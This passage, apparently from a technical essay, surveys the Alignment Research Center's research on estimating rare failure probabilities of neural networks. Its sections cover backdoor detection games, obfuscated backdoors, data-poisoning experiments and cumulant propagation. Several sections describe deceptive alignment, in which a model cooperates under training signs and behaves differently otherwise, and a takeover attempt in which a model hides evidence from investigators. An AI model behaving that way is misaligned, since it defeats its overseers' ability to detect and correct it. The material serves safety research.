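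Developers can also remove the noise. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that logs every update and replays a random selection exactly. On a model with two billion parameters, it took at most 1.19 times the usual training time and 1.11 times the memory. Their log is small because it holds short fingerprints of the weights instead of the weights themselves. Someone could use the log to check that a replay is faithful, but would still have to run the replay to see what happened during training.

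### What a replay leaves unknown

Since a replay ends at the same weights, the failures remain exactly as rare and as hard to find.

The developer would achieve more by using the same compute for tests. Running a network takes about two operations per weight per token, a third of what training on that token takes. With the compute for one replay, the developer of the billion-weight network could run it on 60 billion tokens. That is enough for 60 million tests if each takes 1,000 tokens and we ignore the compute the detector uses. If none of the tests fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ on the failure probability. The replay gives no bound unless the estimator can extract something from the intermediate steps.

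The transcript contains only what training computed. For gradient descent, that means predictions, errors and adjustments on the training examples, for weights that change at every update. If no example triggered the failure, no step shows it, although the steps may show how training built the parts that produce it. The transcript is more useful when training computed a fact that helps estimate the failure probability, as with the 3-SAT formula built around a chosen assignment, or the search in ARC's appendix that keeps an extreme candidate.

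### The most extreme of a million candidates

ARC gives no figures for its candidate search, but a simple example shows how it works. Suppose each candidate θ is a random function that independently assigns 0 or 1, with equal probability, to each of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. Across candidates, the average output has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The training algorithm tries a million candidates and keeps the one with the highest average output. The largest of a million draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's average output is about 0.5024.

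This kind of selection has a larger effect when the outcome is rare. If each input failed with probability one in 1,000, the winner would fail only about 15% more often than a typical candidate, but if the candidates averaged one failing input each, the winner would probably have about nine.

The winner's structure doesn't explain the excess. An estimator given only the fact that the function is random will count untested inputs as evenly split. The sampler treats them as similar to the tested ones, which is correct here. For budgets of roughly 50,000 to 800,000 runs, the sampler has the smaller expected error, so the mechanistic estimator fails to match sampling.

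An observer of the search can fix this with one line stating that θ has the highest average of a million random candidates. The estimator can then estimate θ's average as 0.5024. The highest average varies by only about a quarter of a standard deviation between searches, so a sampler would need more than 16 million runs to do better, enough to check every input. The observer could learn how θ was chosen by reading the training code. A replay would add θ's exact average, which the search calculated.

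### Explanations that nobody can check

The only ways to check the statement about the search are to repeat the search or to run the winner on a large share of its inputs. This is one of ARC's two reasons for letting the estimator G accept an explanation π unchecked. The other is that the train-and-explain conjecture already requires the estimates to be accurate on average over training runs. They would not be if E habitually made false claims, so G doesn't need to check each claim.

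That reasoning is sound if somebody has proved the guarantee for the E in use. It is weaker if E is a learned system and the only evidence for it is its record on common failures, because nobody could then tell whether a claim of bad luck was true or merely convenient. ARC applies the same tolerance even to the original conjecture, which doesn't say where π comes from. If π may include the fact that a search chose the worst θ, ARC sees no reason why it may not include the fact that an all-knowing adversary chose it.

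The candidate search also shows why verification would slow G by a factor of |θ|. Naming one of a million candidates takes 20 bits, so |θ| is 20. Sampling begins to outperform an unadvised estimator at about 50,000 runs. If G may take 20 times as long, it has a million runs, enough to check nearly every input, and it needs no claim about luck. The same holds at larger sizes. The most extreme of 2^|θ| candidates lies about 1.2 × √|θ| standard deviations from the mean, and the number of tests needed to detect a deviation is inversely proportional to its square. Sampling can therefore detect the deviation after a number of tests roughly equal to the number of inputs divided by |θ|, so giving G |θ| times as long always lets it check them all. For a network with a trillion weights, the factor is at least a trillion.

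Cryptography offers a partial way around the problem. A succinct argument is a short string that lets a checker quickly confirm that a long computation gave a certain result. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (Ball and Guan, 2026) uses such arguments for computations too long for the checker to repeat. In principle, E could attach one to the claim that θ won the search. The main obstacle is computing time. Liu and Sharma judge methods of this kind usually too slow to certify training, and cite one that takes up to a second per update for a network of only ten million parameters. A succinct argument would also show only that the computation took place, so it could certify a failure rate that E had measured by testing just as easily as a fact about the network's structure.

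### Short slow programs and long fast ones

ARC's 2026 overview of its agenda suggests that an explanation could be a series of programs rather than a proof or a table of results. In its example, an explanation of AlphaZero might begin with the training code and seed, which are perhaps the shortest description of the network but the slowest to use. A longer program that runs faster would come next, then a still longer and faster one, and so on.

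Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity formalizes the tradeoff between a program's length and its running time. For a string x and a time limit t, K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Raising t can lower this length but never increase it. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) gives the standard upper bound, K^t(x) ≤ |x| + c for a constant c, because a program can always contain x and print it. For a network's weights, K^t is at most the combined length of the code, data and seed when t is at least as long as training takes. For much smaller t, it may be close to the length of the weights.

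Ball and Guan call the difference between the values at a short and a long time limit computational depth. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, they construct functions that expand a short seed into a long string with nearly the maximum depth. Even someone with the seed cannot produce the string quickly without storing something almost as long as the string. Nobody has proved that trained weights have this property, but the result shows that a complete and very short record can be useless to anyone with too little time to expand it.

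A longer program that produces the weights faster does not necessarily explain them, though. A checkpoint taken with 1% of training left, together with the code and the remaining data, produces the weights 100 times faster than the full training run but explains nothing about them. A program that just outputs the stored weights is even faster, and it doesn't explain them either.

Sophistication is an attempt to measure structure separately from length. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) defines it by splitting a description of x into a program p and a data string d. The program must halt on every data string and print x when given d, and p and d together may be at most c bits longer than the shortest description of x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest such p. This p describes a family of strings, and x looks like a typical member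 of it. For a random string, p can be a trivial program that prints its data, so sophistication is almost zero even though Kolmogorov complexity is as high as possible.

This appeals to ARC because its existing estimators work on typical networks. If π described a family in which the trained weights were typical, a method that works on random members of that family might also work on them. Without a time limit, however, the definition gives the wrong answer for AlphaZero. The training code can serve as p and the seed as d, so if the two together are close to the shortest description of the weights, the sophistication is at most the length of the code. ARC therefore wants the time-bounded version, in which p must also run within t steps. When t is much shorter than training, the training code is too slow to serve as p, so p has to describe the family more directly.

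The search for an extreme candidate suggests a reason to also keep the slow programs in the series. The fastest description of the winner is the winner itself, which looks like any other random function. Only the slow program, which searches a million candidates, contains the instruction to keep the highest, and an estimator can reason from that instruction without running the search. Gradient descent's corresponding instruction is to reduce the error on the training data, and nobody knows how to deduce a failure probability from that.

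A series of programs would also suit the estimators that ARC now has in mind. A researcher who had recently returned to ARC described them in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former ARC researcher. The comment describes a family of estimators, one for each computing budget, that share a single explanation about as long as the weights. An estimator with a small budget could run only the fast programs, while one with a larger budget could also run the slower ones. Under this proposal, an estimator may also receive n extra bits of advice for a deliberately chosen question that takes n bits to specify. For example, if a search had picked the most extreme of a million contexts, the estimator could receive about 20 extra bits.

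The definitions may also be a problem. Antunes and colleagues prove that for some strings, a small increase in c, the permitted excess length, lowers the sophistication by three quarters of the string's length. Their theorem concerns the version without a time limit, but an explanation that changed that much with an arbitrary setting would be a poor basis for a safety estimate. In its overview, ARC calls this part of the agenda half-baked and says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

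## Retraining as a way to detect hidden behaviour

Nobody has proved how much a training transcript helps an estimator of failure probabilities. The closest proved results concern backdoors, against which retraining can be a defence. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, ARC, 2025) studies a defender who must decide whether an input sets off a hidden behaviour. The results don't carry over directly, because the defender judges a single input rather than estimating a probability, but they give exact conditions under which new training runs reveal something about an old one.

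### The game between attacker and defender

The game uses functions from a fixed class, such as the networks with a certain architecture. Each function takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1. A round has five steps.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x∗.
3. The attacker sees x∗ and chooses a backdoored function f∗. It must disagree with f on x∗, but the two may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
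4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a new random input, or f∗ and the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is correct for f, and rejecting is correct for f∗.

The defender can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs from D. Guessing wins half the time.

The defender judges a particular input because it can be infeasible to tell whether a model contains a backdoor by examining the model alone. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary of the paper, describes an earlier construction that uses digital signatures to plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the finished weights can find. It may be enough for the defender to recognise the trigger when it arrives, since the developer can then step in.

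The random draw in step 2 makes defence possible. Suppose that every function in the class returns 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker could see x∗ before choosing f, they could choose the function that returns 1 only on x∗ as the original, then remove that exception in the backdoored version by using a function that returns 1 only on some other random input. Whether the defender received the original or the backdoored version, they would see a function with a single 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, so they could only guess.

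### Relearning and voting

The strength of the defence depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules "return 1 if the number is above t" has d = 1, because t can be chosen to give any single number either answer, but no t gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to d. For neural networks, ARC treats d as similar to the number of parameters.

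The defender could win by computing f on the given input and comparing the result with the answer of the suspect function it received. If the suspect function is f∗, the defender doesn't have f, but f∗ agrees with f on nearly all inputs. So the defender draws random inputs from D, labels them with the suspect function and trains a new model on them. A moderately sized sample probably contains no input on which f and f∗ disagree. In that case, the new model learns only from f's answers and can predict f(x∗). The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's answer.

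Larger samples make each prediction more accurate but are more likely to include an input that the attacker changed. The proof uses m − 1 examples, with m about 1/(5ε), so that a sample includes a changed input with probability at most 1/5. An optimal predictor trained on that many examples is wrong with probability at most d/m.

If the defender holds f, the majority is wrong with probability at most 2d/m. If the defender holds f∗, the vote can fail only if at least a quarter of the samples include a changed input, or if at least a quarter of the predictions are wrong for ordinary reasons. The chance of that many ordinary errors is at most 4d/m, and the chance of that many changed samples shrinks towards zero as the defender adds votes. Averaging the two cases gives 3d/m, which is less than 15dε. With enough votes, the defender therefore wins with probability at least

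1 − 15dε.

For d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this guarantee is 98.5%, and each new model trains on 200,000 examples. Even with unlimited computing power, no defender can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, which is 99.95% here. An attacker can hold any defender to this limit by choosing d − 1 inputs with unrelated answers, giving each input a probability of ε, and reversing the answer on whichever input becomes the trigger. Because the answers are unrelated, the others cannot be used to work out what the reversed one was.

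When ε reaches 1/(30d), the guarantee is no better than guessing. For a network with a billion parameters, taking d to be a billion, this threshold is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. ARC argues that the hidden behaviours of interest are rare enough for the defence to apply, because training would remove a behaviour that appeared much more often than once in d inputs. In a run of 20 billion tokens, counting each token as an input, a behaviour with ε = 3 × 10⁻¹¹ would appear less than once on average.

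The optimal predictor takes exponential time, but an efficient learner can replace it if the learner's error rate is at most δ/6. To win with probability 1 − δ, the defender then needs more than 200·ln(1/δ) votes, each from a new model. For δ = 0.01, that is 922 models. If each takes as much compute to train as the original, the defence takes over 900 times the compute of the original training run. The new models don't depend on the input under test, though, so the defender can train them once and reuse them.

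Much of this number comes from convenient constants in the proof. The paper does not calculate what a single new model can achieve, but its reasoning also gives a bound for that case. With m examples and no vote, the average chance of a mistake is at most d/m + mε/2. This bound is smallest at m = √(2d/ε), where it equals √(2dε). For d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, one optimal predictor trained on about 45,000 examples wins at least 95.5% of the time, compared with about 98% for a vote of 922. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit in this game by retraining once.

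### When new models share the fault

Christiano and colleagues doubt that relearning would work on deceptive alignment, the problem for which they study backdoors as an analogy. A deceptively aligned model cooperates when there are signs that it is in training and behaves differently when those signs are missing. Ordinary learning produces this behaviour without an attacker, so a model that learns afresh may acquire the same fault. The trigger also isn't random, because it depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation. The researchers suspect that their voting method succeeds by exploiting this flaw in the analogy.

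The objection is more serious the more often new models share the fault. The paper gives no figures, but suppose that each new model independently repeats the suspect's answer on the trigger with probability q. If q is 0.3, a vote among 101 models misses the fault in about one case in 80,000. If q is 0.7, the vote catches the fault only that often, and adding votes lowers the chance further.

A majority vote also discards the rate of disagreement. Suppose 10% of the new models disagree with the suspect on the trigger, while only 1% disagree with it on a typical input. Most of the new models agree with the suspect on the trigger, but the higher rate of disagreement is still a warning. Retraining becomes uninformative only when the new models agree with the suspect about as often on the trigger as on other inputs.

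Whether retraining exposes a fault depends on its cause. If the fault arose by chance in one run, or if someone edited the weights afterwards, new models will rarely share it, so they will tend to expose it. If someone planted it in the training data, a fresh run on the same data will probably reproduce it. Models trained instead on the suspect model's answers to random inputs will probably avoid it, because those inputs rarely contain the trigger. If the fault follows from the architecture, the data and the training objective, every run may share it, so a unanimous vote would not rule it out.

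These conclusions are nearly reversed for someone estimating a failure probability. Tests of one run's model are good evidence about another's when all runs share a fault. If the fault is an accident of one seed, new runs help a defender recognise the trigger but are misleading about how often the deployed model fails.

The full version of *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) includes a defence that needs no relearning. The defender takes a weighted average of the functions in the class. Each function's weight starts at some prior value and is reduced exponentially with the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the suspect function, at a rate set by a number m. Replacing f with f∗ changes any function's weight by a factor of at most e^(2mε), whatever the trigger is. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and m = 100,000, the factor is about 1.22, so the attacker can change the average only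 slightly.

This guarantee matches the guarantee for voting up to a logarithmic factor, and the authors consider the method more promising for detecting deceptive alignment. It still depends on the prior weighting. ARC worries that many methods preferring "normal" functions would also favour deceptive models, because strategies that reason about consequences may be more general than the alternatives.

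### A defence that costs one evaluation

For some classes of function, such as decision trees, the defender doesn't need to learn anything. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, and each bit's value determines which bit to read next, until the path ends at a leaf that holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that if inputs are uniformly random, a defender can detect backdoors by running the suspect tree once on the given input and rejecting if the tree reads too many different bits.

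A leaf whose path reads k different bits receives a fraction 2^(−k) of random inputs. For a tree with at most s leaves, the defender rejects an input if it reaches a leaf with 2^(−k) ≤ δ/s. There are at most s such leaves, so the defender rejects at most a fraction δ of ordinary random inputs.

The trigger x∗ is also a random input, so its path in the original tree is probably short. Some inputs reach the same leaf as x∗ in each tree. The two trees disagree on x∗, so they disagree on every input in this group, and the group can contain at most a fraction ε of all inputs. If both paths were short, they would fix only a few bits and the group would be too large. The path in the backdoored tree must therefore be long.

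For example, with s = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the defender rejects any path that reads 17 or more bits. The proof requires ε to be below δ²/s², which is 10⁻¹⁰, so the trigger's two paths must read at least 34 bits between them. If the path in the original tree reads at most 16 bits, the path in the backdoored tree reads at least 18, and the defender rejects it.

The known algorithms for learning decision trees generally have to evaluate the tree a number of times at least proportional to the number of input bits. The depth check evaluates it once and uses no random examples, so defence can take less computation than learning. A tree's structure also makes estimation easy, although the paper does not discuss this. Adding up 2^(−k) over all reachable leaves that hold a failure gives the exact failure probability, however small it is.

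The authors call the depth check mechanistic because it uses the way the tree arrives at its answer. They expect such defences to do better against deceptive alignment, since checking the mechanism doesn't rely on newly trained models being free of the fault. But they have few examples, and simple versions of the idea can fail. Thomas Read found a logical formula that behaves like "x₍ₙ₋₁₎ and xₙ" on every input except the one where only the last bit is 0. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a defender who checks the gates one by one sees nothing unusual on the exceptional input. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active only when the first n − 1 bits are all 1.

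Christiano and colleagues also construct a class of functions that a defender can protect efficiently but no efficient algorithm can learn. Each function is a random table except at one input, and its description includes that input, so the defender only has to check whether the given input matches it. They know of no natural class with this property. They also leave open whether a defender can efficiently protect shallow circuits, which are hard to learn under a standard assumption.

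### Where efficient defence is impossible

Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing against general circuits of moderate size, which can express about as much as neural networks. The original and backdoored functions disagree only on the trigger, so ε is 2^(−n), and a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The attacker relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. Relearning doesn't help, because the original function's answers look random to anyone without the attacker's secret key, so no efficient learner can predict them.

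A defender with the key could easily detect the backdoor by computing the original function's answer on the given input and comparing it with the suspect's. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024), a talk on the paper, concludes that it may be useful to examine the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor gets inserted. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the attacker's construction. But ARC considers it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense, given how little people understand of the networks they have tried to reverse-engineer.

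A replay and a fresh run can perform very differently, though the paper does not make this comparison. If we treat the attacker's program as the training process, a replay regenerates the key, which makes the trigger easy to detect. A fresh run generates a new key and a new trigger, so it does not help detect the old one. Yet anyone who knows the program can state the failure probability of every model it produces. If the changed answer on the trigger is the only catastrophe, that probability is exactly 2^(−n) for uniformly random inputs. An estimator could report this figure without examining the model and be right on every run, but its user would still be unable to recognise the trigger.

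### The cryptographic assumptions after the 2026 results

The impossibility theorem assumes that efficient obfuscation is possible and that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) shows how to build the obfuscator if four problems are hard. One involves the groups used in pairing-based cryptography, two involve noisy systems of linear equations, and the last involves very simple pseudorandom generators. The construction requires subexponential security, which roughly means that with keys of length λ, every attack takes at least 2^(λ^c) steps for some constant c above zero.

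The October 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT do not contradict these assumptions, although they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c above zero. Up to constants, OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of n·log log n/√(log n), which is eventually smaller than cn for every positive c but larger than n^c for every c below 1. An attacker could translate a cryptographic problem into a formula and run the new algorithm, but the formula would need at least λ variables, so the attack would still take more than 2^(λ^c) steps for large keys. Lance Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that subexponential algorithms for all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, would require the exponent for 3-SAT to grow more slowly than any fixed power of n, and that the new result is not close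 to that.

Researchers have used the same technique to attack some cryptographic problems directly. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition written with ChatGPT, derives an attack on noisy linear equations with extra algebraic structure, but the underlying solver helps only when the problem is astronomically large. Anthropic has found a separate attack on structured problems that is far faster in theory but needs a quantum computer. The obfuscator uses equations without that structure. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream unstructured systems, with or without a quantum computer, according to a statement by a group of cryptographers, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026).

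There is also some reason to doubt the assumption about groups. 菅野, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* (in Japanese), discusses a paper of November 24, 2026 that presents a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms. Such an attack defeats subexponential security only if it is faster than 2^(λ^c) for every positive c. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unpublished cryptographic findings, so more could change soon. If one of the four assumptions failed, this proof that obfuscation is possible would no longer hold, but the defender still wouldn't have a method for detecting the backdoor.

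### Access to the attacker's computation

ARC suggested a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's whole computation, as an analogy for observing training. No theorem about that version seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and ARC's plan to build an explanation during training is still a research programme. In the nearest follow-up, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the defender knows the attacker's training procedure but not the secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers.

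In this setting, the rule can reach the model only through the labels on the training examples. Kaneko argues that if training installs the rule, the training procedure has learned it from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule with the same accuracy guarantee. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule this way if no efficient algorithm can learn it. The obfuscation theorem does not apply because its attacker writes the backdoored function directly. Retraining works here by reproducing the fault, whereas the voting defence needs new models that lack it.

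Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. The first secret rule depended on whether the number in one hidden position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed this rule on 86% to 94% of new inputs, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, in a way that gradient-based training is known to learn poorly. The attackers' models partly memorised their training examples, but both sides' models did no better than chance on new inputs.

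The defender needs representative, correctly labelled examples of the trigger. In another experiment, triggers were texts that contained every phrase on a secret list, and the defender had to find likely triggers by probing the backdoored model. For lists of one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with the true labels. For three to eight phrases, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and for ten phrases most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. A developer worried about a catastrophe that nobody has seen has no labelled examples. If random draws from D included enough failures to supply the examples, plain sampling could already estimate the failure probability.

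## Building an explanation while the model trains

Kaneko's defender reruns the attacker's training to relearn a hidden rule. ARC hopes to use a training transcript differently, by having a second process follow the original run step by step and record whatever structure each update adds to the weights. These notes would become the explanation π.

ARC pictures the explaining algorithm E running alongside the training algorithm T. T builds up structure in the weights through many small changes that lower the loss (the measure of error that training minimises), and E builds up the explanation π to match. If E uses as much compute as T, the alignment tax (the extra compute needed to make the system safe) is 100%, which ARC considers small compared with the harm of a catastrophe.

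The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares building an explanation during training to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the base case is an estimator for random networks. The inductive step would be a rule that takes the current explanation and one gradient update and returns an explanation of the new weights. In 2026, ARC reported that it had part of the base case and expected the inductive step to be much harder.

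### From monitoring to a safer model

ARC's 2026 overview describes a pipeline with four stages:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Convert that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs, to estimate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophe.
4. Optimise the model against the estimate until it is acceptably small.

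Ordinary training can correct a failure only if it appears in a training example. An estimate that varies smoothly with the weights has a gradient even if no failure has ever been observed, so the fourth stage could make a failure less likely before it first happens. ARC's fuller scheme also adjusts the input distribution to find kinds of input on which the estimated probability of failure is high.

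This last stage requires more of an estimator than the formal guarantee does. If an estimator always answers zero, or reports the average failure rate of a hundred fresh runs, its answer doesn't change with the deployed weights, so it gives training no signal. Optimisation will also push the weights towards any region where the estimate is wrongly low. The formal conjecture allows for this because it fixes the estimator G before the training process T, so T may include training against G, but E must then follow that training too.

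The pipeline produces numbers, and nobody would read the explanation behind them. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers a chess network that sometimes stops trying to win. The estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games, because a good explanation has to include whatever makes trying lead to victory, but no output would state that the network is not trying. For a takeover attempt, the pipeline would estimate how likely an investigation of the incident is to find something horribly wrong. This approach fails if the model can hide the evidence from investigators, and Christiano accepts that this case needs further work.

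### Random networks need no explanation

The base case is multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Random weights have no structure for π to describe, so π can be empty. The task is still nontrivial because a typical value for random networks would not be accurate enough, so the estimator must give the average output of the particular network it receives.

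Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, a method ARC introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer.

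The first layer shows how this works, and the calculation uses only the weights. The inputs are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum that enters a neuron therefore also follows a bell curve, and its variance is the sum of the squares of that neuron's weights. If its standard deviation is σ, the average after ReLU is σ/√(2π), about 0.4σ. Multiplying these averages by the next weight matrix gives the averages of the sums that enter the second layer.

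From the second layer on, the sums no longer follow a bell curve exactly, and the higher cumulants measure the difference. To calculate how ReLU changes these cumulants, the algorithm approximates ReLU with a polynomial, obtained by truncating a Hermite expansion (a series of polynomials suited to bell curves).

Tracking cumulants up to a higher order K takes more computation and gives a better estimate. The mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K as the network's width n grows, and sampling would need about n^K runs to match it. For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm matches sampling up to a constant factor. A version that stores its largest table more compactly is about n times faster than sampling when the target squared error is about 1/n² or smaller. These results depend on careful treatment of cumulants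 in which the same neuron appears more than once. When the researchers removed that treatment, the error stopped falling with width.

In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

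The test on rare events used networks with four hidden layers. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when the incoming sum exceeds 3, and they gave the algorithm about as much computation as N = 5,695 runs of the network. That makes 1/N about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, so the relative error of under 30% at a hundredth of 1/N was for probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶. Cumulant propagation beat every other method tested for probabilities down to nearly 2 × 10⁻⁸.

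The result shows that a mechanistic estimator can give useful answers for probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling. However, the event in this test is rare because it requires many small contributions to add up to an unusually large sum. The chance of that follows from the overall shape of the distribution, which low-order cumulants describe. A hidden trigger could leave that shape almost unchanged.

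### What training changes

Wu and colleagues also tried the fourth stage of the pipeline on a very small scale. They used gradients of the estimate to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with about the same computation per step. They suggest the estimator may get worse as training proceeds, because its guarantees apply to random networks and the smaller network is no longer random once it starts learning.

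An estimator that tracks only averages and covariances can get a probability wrong, as a small example (not ARC's) shows. Let A and B be independent coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and let C be their product. Each of the three averages zero and no two are correlated, so the estimator would put the chance that all three equal +1 at 1/8. The true chance is 1/4, because C must be +1 whenever A and B both are. To detect this connection, the estimator would also have to track a third-order cumulant.

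In a wide random network, such connections between different neurons are weak. Training can make a few of them strong, but there are too many groups of neurons for an estimator to check them all. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million groups of three and nearly 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten. The Alignment Research Center suspects that advice listing the important groups, updated at each gradient step, could extend cumulant propagation to trained networks.

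The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how far off that is. Some of the networks take a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. The smallest of these takes two numbers and has ten weights. Researchers worked out from the weights that it errs only in thin wedges where the two numbers are almost equal, which make up about one input in 13,000. Measuring the accuracy as precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

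For a network with 32 weights, the researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries. For one with 432 weights, they worked out what five of the 16 hidden neurons do but could not use this to produce an estimate competitive with sampling. ARC would regard matching sampling on the 432-weight network as a major breakthrough. The published analyses all start from the finished weights, so they don't test whether watching the training would have helped.

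### A network with one trained layer

ARC's first serious attempt to follow training uses a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights into this layer are random and fixed. Gradient descent trains only the weights out of it, v, to make the network imitate a target function. Cumulant propagation is unreliable here because, for some v, the largest cumulants are not the low-order ones.

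Let f(x) be the sum that enters the final activation function. ARC approximates f by a high-degree polynomial and writes it in terms of Hermite polynomials. With n₀ inputs, the coefficients of degree d fill a d-dimensional table, or tensor, with n₀^d entries. These tensors determine the cumulants of f, which give the network's average output. The mean of f is the degree-zero coefficient, and its variance is a weighted sum of the squares of all the other coefficients. Each higher cumulant is an infinite sum, and each term multiplies several tensors along shared indices.

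The explanation π consists of these tensors. They fit within the permitted length if the estimator's budget, counted in runs of the network, is smaller than the number of hidden neurons, n₁. ARC believes E can learn them in parallel with gradient descent.

A short calculation, again not ARC's, suggests that E would not need to run during training. Since f is a sum over the hidden neurons, each multiplied by its own trained weight, every tensor is a sum of fixed tensors, each multiplied by an entry of v. The final tensors therefore depend only on the final v. Computing them takes about n₁ × n₀^d multiplications. With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, that is about 10¹² for degree three, the highest degree that fits in an explanation of a million numbers. One training update on a single example takes about 10⁸, so in any run of more than about 10,000 updates, E could compute the tensors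 from the finished weights with fewer multiplications than training used.

ARC's first trained test case can therefore show whether an explanation of the right size helps an estimator, but in long runs it can't show that a transcript is necessary. The shortcut fails when gradient descent trains both layers, because f is not linear in the earlier weights.

ARC had not finished working out how to use the tensors. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to add up enough terms by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to multiply the tensors and identify terms small enough to ignore.

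The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not report a solution in its 2026 publications. In May, Wu and colleagues listed trained networks as a key open challenge and thought that handling them would probably require access to the training trajectory. ARC then launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its estimation algorithms for random networks rather than trained ones. In its overview, ARC concedes that continued failure to find structure in simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

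### Compressing the weights

Another of ARC's proposals would reduce the problem of trained networks to the problem of random ones. It treats the network as a program θ, which is efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can rebuild θ in time proportional to the length of θ and then run it. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of weights might be the product of a 1,000 by 10 matrix and a 10 by 1,000 matrix. The two smaller matrices contain 20,000 numbers instead of a million, and rebuilding each weight takes ten multiplications.

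Under the proposal, ARC would first find an estimator that needs no explanation and works for every program that is not efficiently compressible, in the hope that such programs behave like random ones. For any other program, the explanation π would be its compressed version. G would check that π rebuilds θ and then apply the first estimator to π.

Here G can check at least some of π by rebuilding the weights and comparing them with the actual ones. But G can't easily check whether π could be compressed further. If E misses some of the structure, π still passes the first check, and the estimate may be wrong.

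It is not yet known whether E can find the compression in the time that training took. ARC's post calls this unclear but worth exploring. A transcript of training would clearly help in one extreme case. If T produced the weights by running a fast pseudorandom generator on a short seed, then the seed and the generator are an efficient compression. Nobody could feasibly find the seed from the finished weights, but an observer of T could copy it down. This is harder with gradient descent, because structure builds up gradually and may never appear in a compact form.

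The Alignment Research Center has since said that the approach does not quite work as stated. A model might first apply a one-way function to its own weights and then use the result in place of the weights. Any important structure could be in the result, while the weights look random. The estimator may then need a compressed version of the result.

Searching a million random functions for the most extreme one is also a counterexample, though ARC does not apply it here. The selected function has a short description, "the highest of a million", but recovering the function from that description takes a long search. So the function is not efficiently compressible, and an estimator that treats it as a typical random function will get its average wrong.

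π could instead describe a family in which the trained weights are typical, but this version has the same unsolved step. Both versions need E to separate what training selected from what remained random, and ARC has no general method for this.

### Is the explanation a second model?

One objection is that the plan amounts to training a second model and trusting it. The explanation π may be as long as the network and take as much compute to produce. ARC hopes to find π by gradient descent, and nobody will be able to read it. A developer who can't tell whether the network is safe may be no better able to judge the explanation.

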